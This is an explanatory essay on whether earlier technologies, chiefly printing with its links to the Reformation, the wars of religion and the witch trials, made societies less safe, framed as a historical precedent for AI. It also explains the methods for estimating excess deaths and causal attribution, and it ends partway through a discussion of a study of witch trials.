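# Did New Technologies Make Past Societies Less Safe? Historical Precedents for AI

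## What it means for a technology to make a society less safe

New technologies change people's risk of dying young, as well as their work and what they can afford. A factory may pollute a city's water and, a lifetime later, make the pipes used to clean it. Artificial intelligence (AI) now looks capable of changing society on a large scale, and people often look to earlier technological upheavals for an idea of what to expect. Did the technology put people who lived through those upheavals in more danger, and was the total harm large?

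Five cases come up most often:

- Printing with movable type, in Europe from about 1450.
- The Atlantic crossing, from 1492. The European arrival in the Americas was a discovery and not an invention, but ships and navigation made it possible.
- Steam-powered factories, from the late eighteenth century.
- Electric power, from the late nineteenth century.
- The wars and revolutions of 1900 to 1945, with their mass armies, radio and new weapons.

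Commentators draw opposite lessons from this record, and much of their disagreement is about whom to count and over what period. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, finds history reassuring. The art and book historian Drimmer (2025), in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, complains that promoters of AI have turned the press into a slogan that presents each new technology as lifting humanity a stage higher and leaves out the costs. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), on the blog Marginal Revolution, expects AI to do a great deal of harm but more good, as printing did. David Manheim (2026), in *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring*, replies to optimists that the agricultural and industrial revolutions hurt most of the people they immediately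 affected. Cowen and Manheim both think the long run turned out well.

### Safety and the cost of transition

The *Human Development Report 2014* (2014) repeats the United Nations' broad 1994 definition of human security, which covers "the constant threats of hunger, disease, crime and repression" and sudden disruption of people's homes, jobs and communities. Some security scholars would count only violence. Others insist on including hunger and disease because these kill far more people than war does.

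The most useful definition of a society's safety for comparing centuries is how unlikely its members are to die early or suffer serious harm from violence, persecution, disease, hunger or accident. Loss of livelihood needs to be counted separately. A weaver who loses his trade suffers real harm, but there is no common unit for adding that harm to a neighbour's death from cholera. Loss of livelihood affects safety when it leads to hunger or a riot.

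The transition cost of a technology is the harm that people suffer while their society adjusts to it, beyond what they would have suffered without it. The people harmed are often not the ones who benefit. In *AI as the next GPT*, the economist Trajtenberg (2017) writes that today's living standards stand on "the broken backs" of people who helped make progress possible but died before they could benefit from it.

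How much harm a technology does depends heavily on the adjustment lag, the time between the appearance of a harm and the laws, habits or institutions that reduce it. Manheim's example is cholera in the crowded cities of industrial Britain. The physician John Snow traced its source in 1854, and Parliament passed the Public Health Act 21 years later, in 1875. The full lag was longer, because people had been dying of cholera before 1854. Help for displaced workers took even longer. Trajtenberg dates unemployment insurance, retraining and the rest of the welfare state to the years after the Second World War, and doubts that even these can cope with a large structural change.

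Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, coined the term general-purpose technology for a technology that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that makes research in those sectors more productive, leading to further inventions. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, the factory system and electricity among the examples. A technology can transform society without meeting this definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of nuclear weapons, which changed war and diplomacy but have few uses across the economy. Harm from a general-purpose technology is much harder to measure than harm from a weapon. A weapon's victims are fairly easy to connect with it, but the harms and benefits of electricity come through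 thousands of later inventions and are hard to separate from everything else that changed in the same decades.

### Counting excess deaths

In August 2005 the BBC reported that 15 children a week were dying of malnutrition in the Maradi region of Niger. Checchi and Roberts (2005), in *Interpreting and using mortality data in humanitarian emergencies*, use the report to show how little a bare count of deaths reveals. How many children live in Maradi? How many die in an ordinary week? Epidemiologists get round this by comparing the death rate in a crisis with the rate they would expect in normal conditions. Put a technology in the place of the crisis and the sum becomes:

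**excess deaths = (observed death rate − death rate expected without the technology) × population × years**

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, 8 in every 10,000 die by violence each year for 30 years after a new technology arrives. Without the technology, the expected figure would have been 5. The difference of 3 per 10,000 amounts to 3,000 additional deaths a year, or 90,000 over the 30 years.

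Excess deaths depend on how far the death rate rises, how many people are affected and how long the rise lasts, so a small rise that lasts can kill more people than a large, brief one. Checchi and Roberts compare two emergencies. When 400,000 Kurds fled northern Iraq in the spring of 1991, their death rate peaked at 10.4 per 10,000 people a day, and about 6,200 more people died than in normal times. Among 1.3 million displaced people in northern Uganda, the rate averaged only 1.54 per 10,000 a day in the first seven months of 2005, against a normal 0.44. This amounted to about 28,000 excess deaths, but the world's press covered the emergency far less. Judging historical cases by the most dramatic episodes can therefore be misleading.

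The expected rate is the weak point of the calculation because nobody ever observes it. It is the rate that would have occurred had the technology not arrived, or arrived later. The obvious substitute, the rate just before the technology arrived, may mislead. In *A method for small-area estimation of population mortality in settings affected by crises*, Checchi, Testa and colleagues (2022) note that death rates may already have been falling before a crisis and would plausibly have kept falling. If violence in the invented country would have averaged 4 per 10,000 over the period instead of 5, the technology's toll rises to 120,000. If a war was coming anyway and the expected rate was 7, the toll drops to 30,000. Each one-point change in the expected rate changes the toll by 30,000 deaths. Checchi and colleagues point out that decades of conflict in Afghanistan and the eastern Congo have left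 no normal period to measure. The expected rate is hardly easier to estimate for sixteenth-century Europe.

Asking what would have happened if a technology had never arrived can also give quite a different answer from asking what would have happened if it had arrived later. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe the largest technological changes as practically irreversible: trying to eliminate electricity today would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people, since hospitals and trade depend on it. A world that never got electricity is therefore hard to imagine in any detail. A world that got it 20 years later is easier to imagine, but some of the same harms would only have been delayed by 20 years.

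Population changes also complicate comparisons over long periods. Checchi and colleagues allow population to differ between the actual and the imagined world because a crisis drives people from their homes. A technology that improves the food supply can instead increase the population. If better harvests allowed the invented country to grow from 10 million people to 12 million, while violent deaths stayed at 5 per 10,000 people a year, it would have 1,000 more violent deaths a year, but nobody would be in greater danger. The death rate is therefore a better guide than the number of deaths to whether people became less safe.

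### How much of the harm to assign to the technology

The figure of 90,000 deaths in the example assumes an expected rate that already accounts for everything except the technology. Historians rarely have such a rate, and more often know only that violence rose from 5 to 8 per 10,000 during decades that also had bad harvests and a disputed throne. They then have to judge what fraction of the rise the technology caused, which is its attribution share. If the share is a fifth, the technology caused 18,000 of the deaths, and the other 72,000 would have happened without it.

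Shares of this kind need not add up to 100%, because one outcome can depend on several causes at once. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, begin with the example of a light switch. Flipping the switch turns on the light only if the wiring, power supply and bulb are already in place, though the switch may seem to be the only cause.

Rothman and Greenland give an example using hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who neither smoke nor drink, the rate is 1 case per 100,000 a year. It is 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke, and 12 for those who do both. If the last group had never smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk alcohol, it would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to more than 140% because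 many of the cases needed both causes. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of such shares has no upper limit.

Several causes can contribute to the same death, so explaining a harm by other causes does not rule out a technology. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet and alcohol and replied that too little was left over for work to cause that much. Rothman and Greenland call the reply fallacious, since work and smoking can both contribute to the same tumour. A historian makes the same mistake by arguing that religion, dynastic rivalry and hunger already explain a war and so leave no role for the printing press. Likewise, attributing half the deaths in a war to a technology does not excuse the rulers who started it, and anyone who adds up tolls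 cause by cause will count some of the dead twice.

The causes a researcher can identify also depend on what varies among the places compared. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain strains of fowl when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is hereditary. A neighbour who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds white corn, will think the diet causes it. Similarly, a study of towns that all had a given technology can attribute differences in safety only to other factors, such as politics, religion or wealth. To find the technology's effect, a researcher needs to compare places that were alike in those respects but differed in whether they had it.

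### Natural experiments and instrumental variables

Events sometimes come close to an experiment that nobody could run, such as assigning printing presses to towns by lot and waiting a century. In these natural experiments, some places or people get something, or get it earlier, for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study.

The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) explains natural experiments with an example. American men born in the 1930s earned on average 7% more for each additional year of education. Schooling may not have caused the difference, because people who do well at school might have earned more anyway. The economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used birthdays to get around this problem. Children born in the same calendar year start school on the same date, but they can legally leave when they turn 16 or 17, depending on the state.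 A child born in January can therefore leave after less schooling than a child born in December. Men born in the first quarter of the year did have slightly less education on average, and they earned slightly less as adults.

Date of birth serves here as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome (pay) only through the thing under study (schooling). The calculation divides the difference in pay between people born early and late in the year by the difference in their schooling. For example, if people born early in the year had a tenth of a year less school and earned 0.9% less, a full year of school would raise pay by 9%. Angrist and Krueger's actual estimate was also 9%.

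This method assumes that the instrument affects the outcome only through the factor being studied. If children born in January earned less for some other reason, such as being the oldest in their class, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to schooling. With a historical technology, the instrument might be a town's distance from the workshop where the first makers trained, which affects how early the town got the machine. The comparison is sound as long as distance doesn't affect violence in any other way. If armies also used the road from the workshop to the town, the method could attribute violence by soldiers to the machine.

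Even with a sound instrument, the result applies only to people whose behaviour the natural experiment changed, as Angrist and his colleague Guido Imbens showed. In this case, those were pupils who left school when the law first let them. The result does not cover pupils bound for university, who would have stayed on whatever their birthday. Similarly, a study that uses distance as its instrument does not cover a capital city that would have bought the new machine at any distance, though the machine may have mattered most there. A second limitation is worse for the study of wars. Comparing towns that adopted a technology early with those that adopted it late measures only the difference between them, so if the technology helped to start a war that burned both, the comparison leaves out that harm.

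### How the measure changes the verdict

Two people can accept every figure in the invented example and still disagree about whether the technology made the country less safe.

They may disagree about whether to count deaths in absolute numbers or as a share of the population. The 90,000 excess deaths amount to 0.9% of a population of 10 million, spread over 30 years. Suppose an epidemic kills 30,000 people on an island of 100,000. That is a third as many deaths, but 30% of the inhabitants. The first event is worse in absolute numbers, but the second is much worse for someone choosing which of the two places to live in. Absolute counts also make recent centuries look worse, because more people were alive to die in them.

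When a society is already dangerous, many additional deaths can amount to a small percentage increase. A rise from 5 to 8 deaths per 10,000 people is an increase of 60%, while a rise from 50 to 53 is an increase of 6%, though both add the same number of deaths. Under one standard widely used by relief agencies, an emergency begins when the death rate doubles from its local baseline. Checchi and Roberts observe that under this rule a region like Darfur, with a high normal death rate, must lose far more people than an eastern European country before the situation counts as an emergency.

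Industrialisation made war much deadlier if only combat deaths are counted, but the comparison is far less clear if deaths from hunger are included. A commenter on Manheim's essay saw a huge increase in soldiers killed in combat after industrialisation. The commenter also noted that the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 had an extremely high death rate, mostly from starvation and failed crops, which other technologies had largely remedied by the First World War.

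Whether a technology made a society less safe also depends on the period counted. Suppose that after its 30 bad years the invented country settles down, and that for the next 270 years the technology keeps the annual rate of violent deaths 1 per 10,000 below what it would otherwise have been. That prevents 270,000 deaths, three times the number lost in the bad years, so the technology saves a net 180,000 lives over three centuries. It was still a disaster for the generation that lived through its arrival, who saw none of the later gains. The longer count also rests on weaker evidence, because it requires guessing how much violence the tenth generation would have faced without the technology.

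Finally, the answer depends on whose deaths we count. Suppose the 10 million people belong to two societies, an inventing nation of 2 million and its 8 million neighbours. Among the inventors, violent deaths fall by 1 per 10,000 each year, which spares 6,000 lives over 30 years. Among the neighbours, whom the inventors can now conquer, violent deaths rise by 4 per 10,000 each year, and 96,000 more people die. The net increase is still 90,000 deaths. Someone who studied only the inventing nation's records would correctly conclude that life there became safer, but would miss the deaths among its neighbours.

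## Cheap printing, the Reformation and the wars of religion

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. In 1517 Martin Luther, a professor at Wittenberg, attacked the Catholic Church's trade in indulgences, certificates that promised to shorten the punishment for sin. His protest grew into the Protestant Reformation, which split western Christianity. Over the next 130 years, Europeans fought wars in which millions died.

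Printing caused those deaths only if cheap copies spread Luther's case further than preachers and scribes could have done alone, cities and princes broke with Rome partly as a result, and the division led to wars that Europe would otherwise have escaped. The evidence is very good for the effect of cheap copies, reasonable for the effect on cities, and much thinner for the wars. Printing was at most one of several causes of the wars.

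### What the press did to copying

Before 1450, one man needed about a year to copy a Bible, according to lecture slides from Boston University, *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024). A printer could set the type for a page once and then make hundreds of copies. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) estimates that book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) estimates a fall of about 85% and attributes part of it to better papermaking and oil-based ink. By 1500, printers had produced nearly 8 million books, perhaps more than Europe's scribes had copied in the previous thousand years.

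The printing press spread fairly slowly at first. Good type required an exact mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which printers kept secret, and the first known published instructions date from 1540. A full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in 4 to 10 years. Dittmar counts 205 European cities that had adopted the press by 1500, about one in nine of the cities in his data.

Early printers also had trouble selling what they made. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird* (2026), the historian Ada Palmer says printed books were mass-produced in a world with no network for distributing mass-produced goods. A small German town had few buyers for hundreds of copies of one title. Gutenberg went bankrupt, and so did his apprentices and the bank that seized his press. In Palmer's account, printers began to make money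 only in the 1490s, after the trade had moved to Venice, where they could send a few copies with each departing ship.

Transport stayed expensive. Dittmar cites contracts under which moving a book about 360 kilometres added 20% to its price. Printers therefore seldom shipped popular texts far. Instead, printers in other towns reprinted them from a single copy, and there was no copyright law to prevent this. This helped religious dissidents, because the authorities could not suppress a text by seizing one workshop's stock.

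### Ten million pamphlets

Luther's supporters argued mostly in pamphlets of about eight pages, which were cheap and easy to hide. The economist Qiyi Charlotte Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, reports historians' estimate that printers produced about ten million pamphlets between 1518 and 1530. Nobody counted them at the time, so historians multiply the number of editions, at least 10,000 between 1500 and 1530, by an average print run of 1,250 or more. The total could be wrong by several million, but catalogues of surviving pamphlets clearly show that output was enormous.

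The pamphlets also travelled fast. Luther said that his Ninety-five Theses had spread through almost all of Germany in a fortnight. By the end of 1517 printers had issued his writings in Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel, and in January 1518 papal theologians were examining the theses in Rome. According to Palmer, a pamphlet took 17 days to get from Wittenberg to London. A decade earlier, she says, pamphlets had taken months to cross Europe, and opponents of the Church could not have coordinated as they now did.

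Most people could not read, but print still reached them through speech. Preachers took arguments from pamphlets, peddlers recited the titles of illustrated broadsheets to attract buyers, and literate bystanders explained the rest. Historians who doubt the importance of printing, among them Robert Scribner, cite widespread illiteracy and stress sermons, conversation and reading aloud. But speech and print spread the message together, so the importance of preaching does not by itself make print less important.

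Rubin describes how historians have disagreed over whether printing caused the Reformation. In their classic 1958 history of the book, Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin called the idea that the Reformation was the child of the printing press a "ridiculous thesis". Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in 1979 that printing had changed the audience for texts as well as their supply. She argued that it raised the standing of the urban middle classes, who had reason to resent the Church and the landed nobility, and let people quietly support a cause that had no advocate in their own parish. This quiet support is especially hard to measure because it left few records.

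### How cities changed confession

In a typical German city, a few priests and scholars who had read Luther, or the Zürich reformer Huldrych Zwingli, began to question Church practices from the pulpit. Either the townspeople pressed the council to support them, or the council itself invited sympathetic preachers. Once a city accepted the Reformation, it usually abolished the clergy's privileges and confiscated or destroyed the Church's wealth, so councils had political and financial motives that did not depend on pamphlets. Fifty of the 65 imperial cities, which owed allegiance to the emperor rather than to a local prince, accepted the Reformation at least for a time.

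Rubin compared cities of similar size, location, political status and Church presence, and found that those with a press by 1500 were 9 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points more likely by 1600. He found no clear difference for 1530, although pamphlets should have mattered most in the early years. Before these adjustments, cities with a press were slightly less likely to turn Protestant. Printers set up in large cities and in the seats of bishops, which tended to stay Catholic.

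Rubin suspected that something he could not observe, such as literacy before printing, was hiding part of the effect. Literate Church centres would have wanted presses and also resisted Luther. To address this, he used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. Gutenberg's former associates carried the secret of casting type outwards from Mainz, so nearer cities were more likely to get a press early, and distance should not have affected religion in any other way. The estimated effect rose to 52 percentage points in 1530, 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), the published version, reports an effect of at least 29 points by 1600. A 29-point effect would mean that if 30% of comparable cities without a press were Protestant, 59% of those with one were.

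That is a huge effect, and the gap between 11 points and 29 is a reason for caution. The instrument may have removed a bias, as Rubin believes, or introduced one. *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2021) puts the effect at 33 points in 1530 and 36 in 1600, but it also uses distance from Mainz, so it does little to settle which explanation is right.

The estimates also apply only where a city's religion was in doubt. Rubin's calculation leaves out Italy and Spain, where every city stayed Catholic. Italy had more early printing cities than Germany (56 to 40, by Dittmar's count), but Germany had free cities and many princes with the power to protect a heretic.

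*New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) examines what printers produced and how many competed. A monopolist with secure business from the Church had little reason to risk printing Luther, but a printer with local rivals had to look for whatever would sell. A column on the research, Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), reports that one additional firm just before the Reformation was associated with about 20% more Protestant content. The largest difference was between cities with two or three firms and cities with one or none.

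Livelier, more rebellious towns may have had more competition among printers anyway, so Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers as a natural experiment. A death could disrupt the local market and let in new firms, and its timing had no obvious connection with the town's religious leanings. The results held up. Cities with more Protestant printing were also more likely to change their institutions, for example by passing laws that established the Reformation. This evidence does not depend on distance from Mainz.

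### Faster growth in printing cities

Printing also brought benefits in the same decades. Dittmar found that cities with a press before 1500 grew 60% faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities, though they had grown no faster in the century before. Estimates of their additional growth range from 20 to 78 percentage points depending on the method, and the highest again relies on distance from Mainz.

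Dittmar attributes much of the gain to commercial knowledge. Printers published hundreds of manuals that taught merchants to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep double-entry accounts. Ports gained the most because merchants there had cheap transport and could use the new methods.

City growth is evidence of prosperity, but only weak evidence of safety. More people died in the cities of this period than were born there, and the cities grew only because migrants kept arriving. Migrants drawn to a printing city may have earned better wages but died younger. Palmer traces the germ theory of disease back to printed editions of ancient authors, in which medical students read about atoms. If she is right, printing eventually saved a great many lives, but centuries too late to help the people who lived through its arrival.

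The economic benefit of printing was uneven. Between 1500 and 1800, Germany's printing cities grew more slowly than its other cities. Dittmar connects this with the Thirty Years' War, and notes that the war was related to printing, which had helped to spread the religious division behind it.

### The dispute over distance

Zhao argues that studies based on distance from Mainz or Wittenberg wrongly assume that ideas and technologies spread outwards in circles. Between 1517 and 1530, 63 European cities printed Luther, and Zhao found no relation between a city's distance from Wittenberg and the year it began printing him. In a sample of 904 editions of his pamphlets, nearly half came from presses more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg. When printers within and beyond that distance issued the same pamphlet, the more distant ones were on average only about a month behind.

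She similarly argues that distance from Mainz should hardly have mattered to a town that wanted a press in the 1490s. By 1480 printers were at work in more than 120 cities across 12 present-day countries, so the town could find a printer much closer than Mainz.

The economist Davide Cantoni had found that cities closer to Wittenberg were more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Zhao checked this result with a placebo test, which repeats a calculation using something that should have no effect. She replaced Wittenberg with 25 other places, and 24 of them also gave a statistically significant result. They included Vienna, the seat of the Catholic Habsburg dynasty, and Trier, which she chose because Karl Marx was born there. Taken literally, the estimates would mean that being close to Rome, the seat of the papacy, made a city Protestant, with more than three times the effect of being close to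 Wittenberg.

Zhao attributes this to the resemblance between neighbouring places. They share languages, rulers and trade routes, so almost anything that varies gradually across a map will correlate with distance from almost any point. She confirmed this on artificial maps by making an outcome depend entirely on distance from one random point. Distance from a second, irrelevant point still appeared to explain the outcome in 94% of trials. When the outcome spread from 50 centres at once, the irrelevant point passed a stricter test 60% of the time.

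The objection is serious because distance from Mainz may reflect anything else that changes with distance from the Rhineland. Rubin controlled for each city's distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, and checked that distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had bishops or were free imperial cities. Dittmar ran his own placebo test, with Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg in place of Mainz, and only Mainz gave a significant result. But he tested city growth, not religion, and used only five alternative cities. Zhao's 25 places were substitutes for Wittenberg, not Mainz, so they weaken the case for Mainz more by analogy than directly.

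The 29-point estimate is therefore best treated as unreliable, though the effect probably exists. Rubin's simpler comparison, which gives 9 to 11 points, does not use the instrument, but unobserved differences between cities may distort it. The findings on competition rest on separate evidence. In Zhao's data, Luther's pamphlets crossed the Holy Roman Empire, the German and neighbouring territories under the emperor, within weeks, which suggests that printing had a greater reach. If towns without a press could read or hear the same pamphlets almost as soon as towns with one, comparing the two groups misses much of printing's effect.

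### From pamphlets to armies

Printing's most direct connection with mass violence is the German Peasants' War of 1524 to 1526. Earlier rural revolts in Germany were common but usually stayed local. In a book on the war, the historian Thomas Kaufmann argues that printing linked rebels in different regions, above all through the Twelve Articles, a list of demands that became their common programme. Luther condemned the rising, and Lutheran and Catholic armies both took part in the slaughter that ended it, according to Liberty Magazine's *The Reformation and Wars of Religion*. The usual estimate is up to 100,000 dead. Fabian Wahl, in *The Long-Run Effects of Popular Uprisings*, found a lasting decline in urban construction in the area of the fighting, mostly in the south. Kaufmann's argument is plausible, but it rests on how one revolt unfolded, and we can't know how that revolt would have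 gone without the Twelve Articles.

The later wars had a longer chain of causes. Rulers believed that political loyalty required religious unity, so they suspected subjects who changed confession of being rebels who might have allies abroad. In the Low Countries the Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555. Emperor Charles V went to war with a league of Protestant princes in 1546. In France, Calvinist churches multiplied during the 1550s, and Catholics and Protestants fought a series of civil wars from 1562 to 1598. In 1618 Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled against their Habsburg king. Their revolt set off the Thirty Years' War, which eventually drew in Denmark, Sweden, Spain and France.

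Historians commonly estimate that the French wars killed between 2 million and 4 million people, and the Thirty Years' War between 4.5 million and 8 million. Given populations of roughly 18 million in France and 20 million in the Empire, these figures imply about 30 to 60 deaths per 10,000 people a year in France for 36 years, and 75 to 130 in the Empire for 30 years. Losses varied widely from place to place. Dittmar cites falls in population of up to 30% in north-eastern Germany, and the Dutch city of Leiden lost a third of its people when Spanish forces besieged it in the 1570s.

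Weapons caused only a small part of the deaths in the Thirty Years' War. Perhaps half a million soldiers died in combat, but far more people, soldiers included, died of plague, typhus, dysentery and hunger. Armies lived by taking grain and livestock from villages and carried infections along their routes, while refugees crowded into walled towns, where disease spread easily.

This makes the toll harder to estimate. No government recorded deaths for the whole Empire, so historians work from parish registers and tax lists that survive only for some places. If a village shrank by a third, some of its people may have fled, and part of the decline came from fewer births. Plague also struck Europe repeatedly in peacetime, so the epidemics of the 1630s would have killed some people even without the war, though probably far fewer.

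### Other reasons to fight

Europe's rulers had reasons to fight before Luther. France, Spain and the Habsburgs had been at war over Italy since 1494, and Palmer describes those campaigns as larger and nastier than anything before them, with bigger cannons and more mercenaries. In the later wars, dynastic interest often overrode religion. Catholic France subsidised Protestant Sweden in the Thirty Years' War and in 1635 joined the fighting against the Catholic Habsburgs.

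Taxes and the growth of the state also caused conflict. Rulers who wanted larger armies needed more money and tighter control over nobles and cities, who resisted. The Dutch revolted against Spanish taxes and troops as well as the persecution of Protestants. The theologian William Cavanaugh, quoted by Our Daily Bread Ministries, argues that the transfer of power to the emerging state was the most significant cause of the violence. He is right that "religious wars" is too simple a name, but a noble who resented a tax could raise a much larger army when thousands of people also believed their salvation was at stake, and religion gave him allies in countries where the tax did not apply.

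The climate was also getting worse. The Little Ice Age, a long cold period that was especially harsh in the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, shortened growing seasons and ruined harvests. Palomar College's *Religious Wars* treats it as a second major cause of conflict and of the savagery of many of these wars. Cold weather could have killed many people even without the Reformation. In China, millions died in the 1640s, when drought, famine and epidemics helped to bring down the Ming dynasty. Climate can't explain why a war began in Prague in 1618, but it probably explains part of the difference between the low death tolls and the high ones.

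Murat Iyigun (2008), in *Luther and Suleyman*, used records of violent conflict from 1401 to 1700 to argue that the Ottoman advance also helped Protestantism survive its early years. Charles V needed the Protestant princes' help against the sultan, so he could not risk crushing them. Without the Ottoman threat, Luther's movement might have ended as a local heresy, even with its printed pamphlets selling widely.

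### Wars without printing, and printing without wars

Bohemia had a religious war a generation before Gutenberg. The Czech preacher Jan Hus attacked indulgences and the wealth of the clergy a century before Luther did, and a Church council had him burned in 1415. His followers rose in 1419 and defeated a series of crusades against them before the fighting ended in the mid-1430s. They spread their message with sermons, songs and handwritten tracts. A popular movement against Rome could therefore start, arm itself and survive without the printing press.

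Hussite armies raided deep into neighbouring lands, but their church took lasting root only in Bohemia and Moravia. Luther's ideas, by contrast, were in print from the Netherlands to Switzerland within about a year. This suggests that printing affected how widely a religious revolt spread more than whether one could happen. But it is only one comparison, and the cases differed in other ways. For example, Hus's movement was tied to Czech resentment of Germans, which limited its appeal in neighbouring lands.

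China and Korea had printing before Europe did, but neither had anything like the European wars of religion in the centuries that followed. Boston University dates movable characters in China to around 1000, and Chinese printers had carved whole pages into wooden blocks before then. Korean printers were casting metal type by the fourteenth century. Neither country had a single church that claimed sole authority over salvation, or dozens of princes who could gain land and independence by leaving it. The Chinese state also used printing to spread the texts on which it examined future officials, which helped keep the educated class in agreement.

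Korea is a weaker test than China because the royal court controlled much of the metal type and used it for small editions aimed at officials and scholars, so Koreans had the technology without large numbers of cheap copies. China did have cheap books, and religious sects inspired several rebellions there. In the 1840s Hong Xiuquan, a failed examination candidate, built a new creed partly on a printed Protestant tract he had picked up in Canton. The Taiping Rebellion, which he led from 1850 to 1864, killed at least 20 million people by most estimates, making it deadlier than any European war up to that time. China had been printing for about a thousand years before it had such a war.

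Printing was neither necessary nor sufficient for religious war. It was most dangerous where one church claimed a monopoly of truth and rival rulers stood to gain from breaking it. No study has measured what share of the 6.5 million to 12 million deaths in France and the Empire can be attributed to printing. A tenth would be 650,000 to 1.2 million deaths, and half would be 3.25 million to 6 million. The share could be high even if the dynastic, fiscal and climatic explanations are also right, because several causes were needed at once. Without the press, Europe would probably have had fewer Protestants but still had large wars, so printing's net toll is likely to be well below the full count, though it could still run into the millions.

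### How the danger declined

Rulers tried censorship first. Dittmar notes that governments, guilds and the Church had barely regulated printing as it grew. In 1521, less than four years after the theses, the Edict of Worms banned Luther's writings throughout the Empire. The ban failed almost completely. Zhao counts at least 778 editions of Luther's pamphlets from 27 cities by about 1525, and printers commonly put a false place of publication on the cover. Where a single authority controlled both the courts and the presses, as in Spain, censors kept Protestant books scarce, but they relied on an Inquisition that itself endangered dissenters. Palmer observes that censors also often worried about the wrong things. For example, inspectors who raided an underground bookshop in eighteenth-century France ignored Voltaire and Rousseau and were outraged by treatises on the Trinity.

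Peace came from agreements about who could worship where, and they took far longer.

| Year | Measure | Years after Luther's theses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1555 | Peace of Augsburg, in the Empire | 38 | Covered only Catholics and Lutherans |
| 1598 | Edict of Nantes, in France | 81 | Louis XIV revoked it in 1685 |
| 1648 | Peace of Westphalia, in the Empire | 131 | Left out smaller sects |
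| 1689 | Toleration Act, in England | 172 | Left out Catholics |

The Peace of Augsburg let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, and allowed subjects who disagreed to sell their property and leave. It came 31 years after the Peasants' War began and largely kept the peace between the Empire's religious groups for six decades. But it gave no rights to Calvinists, whose numbers then grew, and Catholics and Protestants never agreed on who owned the Church lands that changed hands after 1555. Both disputes contributed to the Thirty Years' War.

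The Peace of Westphalia corrected these faults. It recognised Calvinism and set the ownership of Church property and the right to public worship largely as they had stood in 1624. A prince who converted could no longer make his subjects convert too, which removed much of the reason for neighbours to fight over his religion. European states went on fighting large wars after 1648, but seldom over differences between Christian denominations.

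Toleration of individuals took even longer than truces between armed churches. England let its pre-publication licensing of books lapse in 1695, and by then Protestant dissenters could worship legally. France became less tolerant when Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes. Perhaps 200,000 Protestants fled, and those who stayed could not legally marry or register their children outside the Catholic Church until 1787.

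## Printed manuals and the European witch trials

Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000. The trials killed far fewer people than the wars of religion, but they allow a more direct test of whether printed books led to killing. Court records give the place and date of many trials, and library catalogues give the same details for the manuals that taught judges how to conduct them.

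*Witch Trials* (Leeson and Russ 2017) dates 60% of the prosecutions to between 1560 and 1630. If executions followed the same pattern, courts killed about 390 people a year in that period, or roughly one in every 200,000 inhabitants of the countries with records. That is less than a thousandth of the death rate in the Holy Roman Empire during the Thirty Years' War. The danger was much greater in some places. More than half the prosecutions took place within 300 miles of Strasbourg, and surviving records show 5,691 deaths in Switzerland, which had about a million people.

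### What the *Malleus* added

Medieval Europeans widely believed in harmful magic, but the authorities seldom prosecuted it. In 1258 Pope Alexander IV issued a rule to prevent witchcraft prosecutions. In the fifteenth century some theologians developed a theory that witches had made pacts with the devil and were conspiring against Christian society. At first few people outside the clergy knew of this theory.

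Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, published the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches") in Speyer in 1487. Church authorities had obstructed his witch-hunts, so he addressed the book to princes and their courts. Earlier works had described witchcraft mainly as a moral problem. Kramer combined the conspiracy theory about witches with practical instructions that a town judge could follow to investigate, interrogate and convict suspects.

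Judges needed such instructions because witchcraft was very hard to prove. Johnson and Koyama (2011), in *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France*, explain that courts following Roman and Church law required either two eyewitnesses or a confession, and nobody could witness a pact with the devil. The law allowed torture but limited it, and a confession was supposed to contain facts that an innocent person could not know. Writers on witchcraft argued that the ordinary rules did not apply to such a secret and dangerous crime. Kramer told judges that they could accept hearsay and hold suspects indefinitely. The French jurist Jean Bodin later claimed that regular procedure would punish fewer than one witch in a million.

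These methods also produced new suspects. In 1599 an interrogator in Bazuel, in northern France, questioned a widow named Reine Perceval, who denied being a witch. Under torture she confessed and named women she had supposedly seen dancing at the devil's sabbath. Several came from the next village, so the accusations could spread there.

### A test in 553 cities

Three sociologists published the most direct test of the *Malleus*'s influence in 2024. They recorded the date of the first witch trial, if any, in each of 553 cities and larger towns in and around the Empire from 1400 to 1650. Only about a quarter held one. Printers in nine cities issued 28 editions of the book by 1650, and the sociologists asked whether first trials became more likely after new editions appeared.

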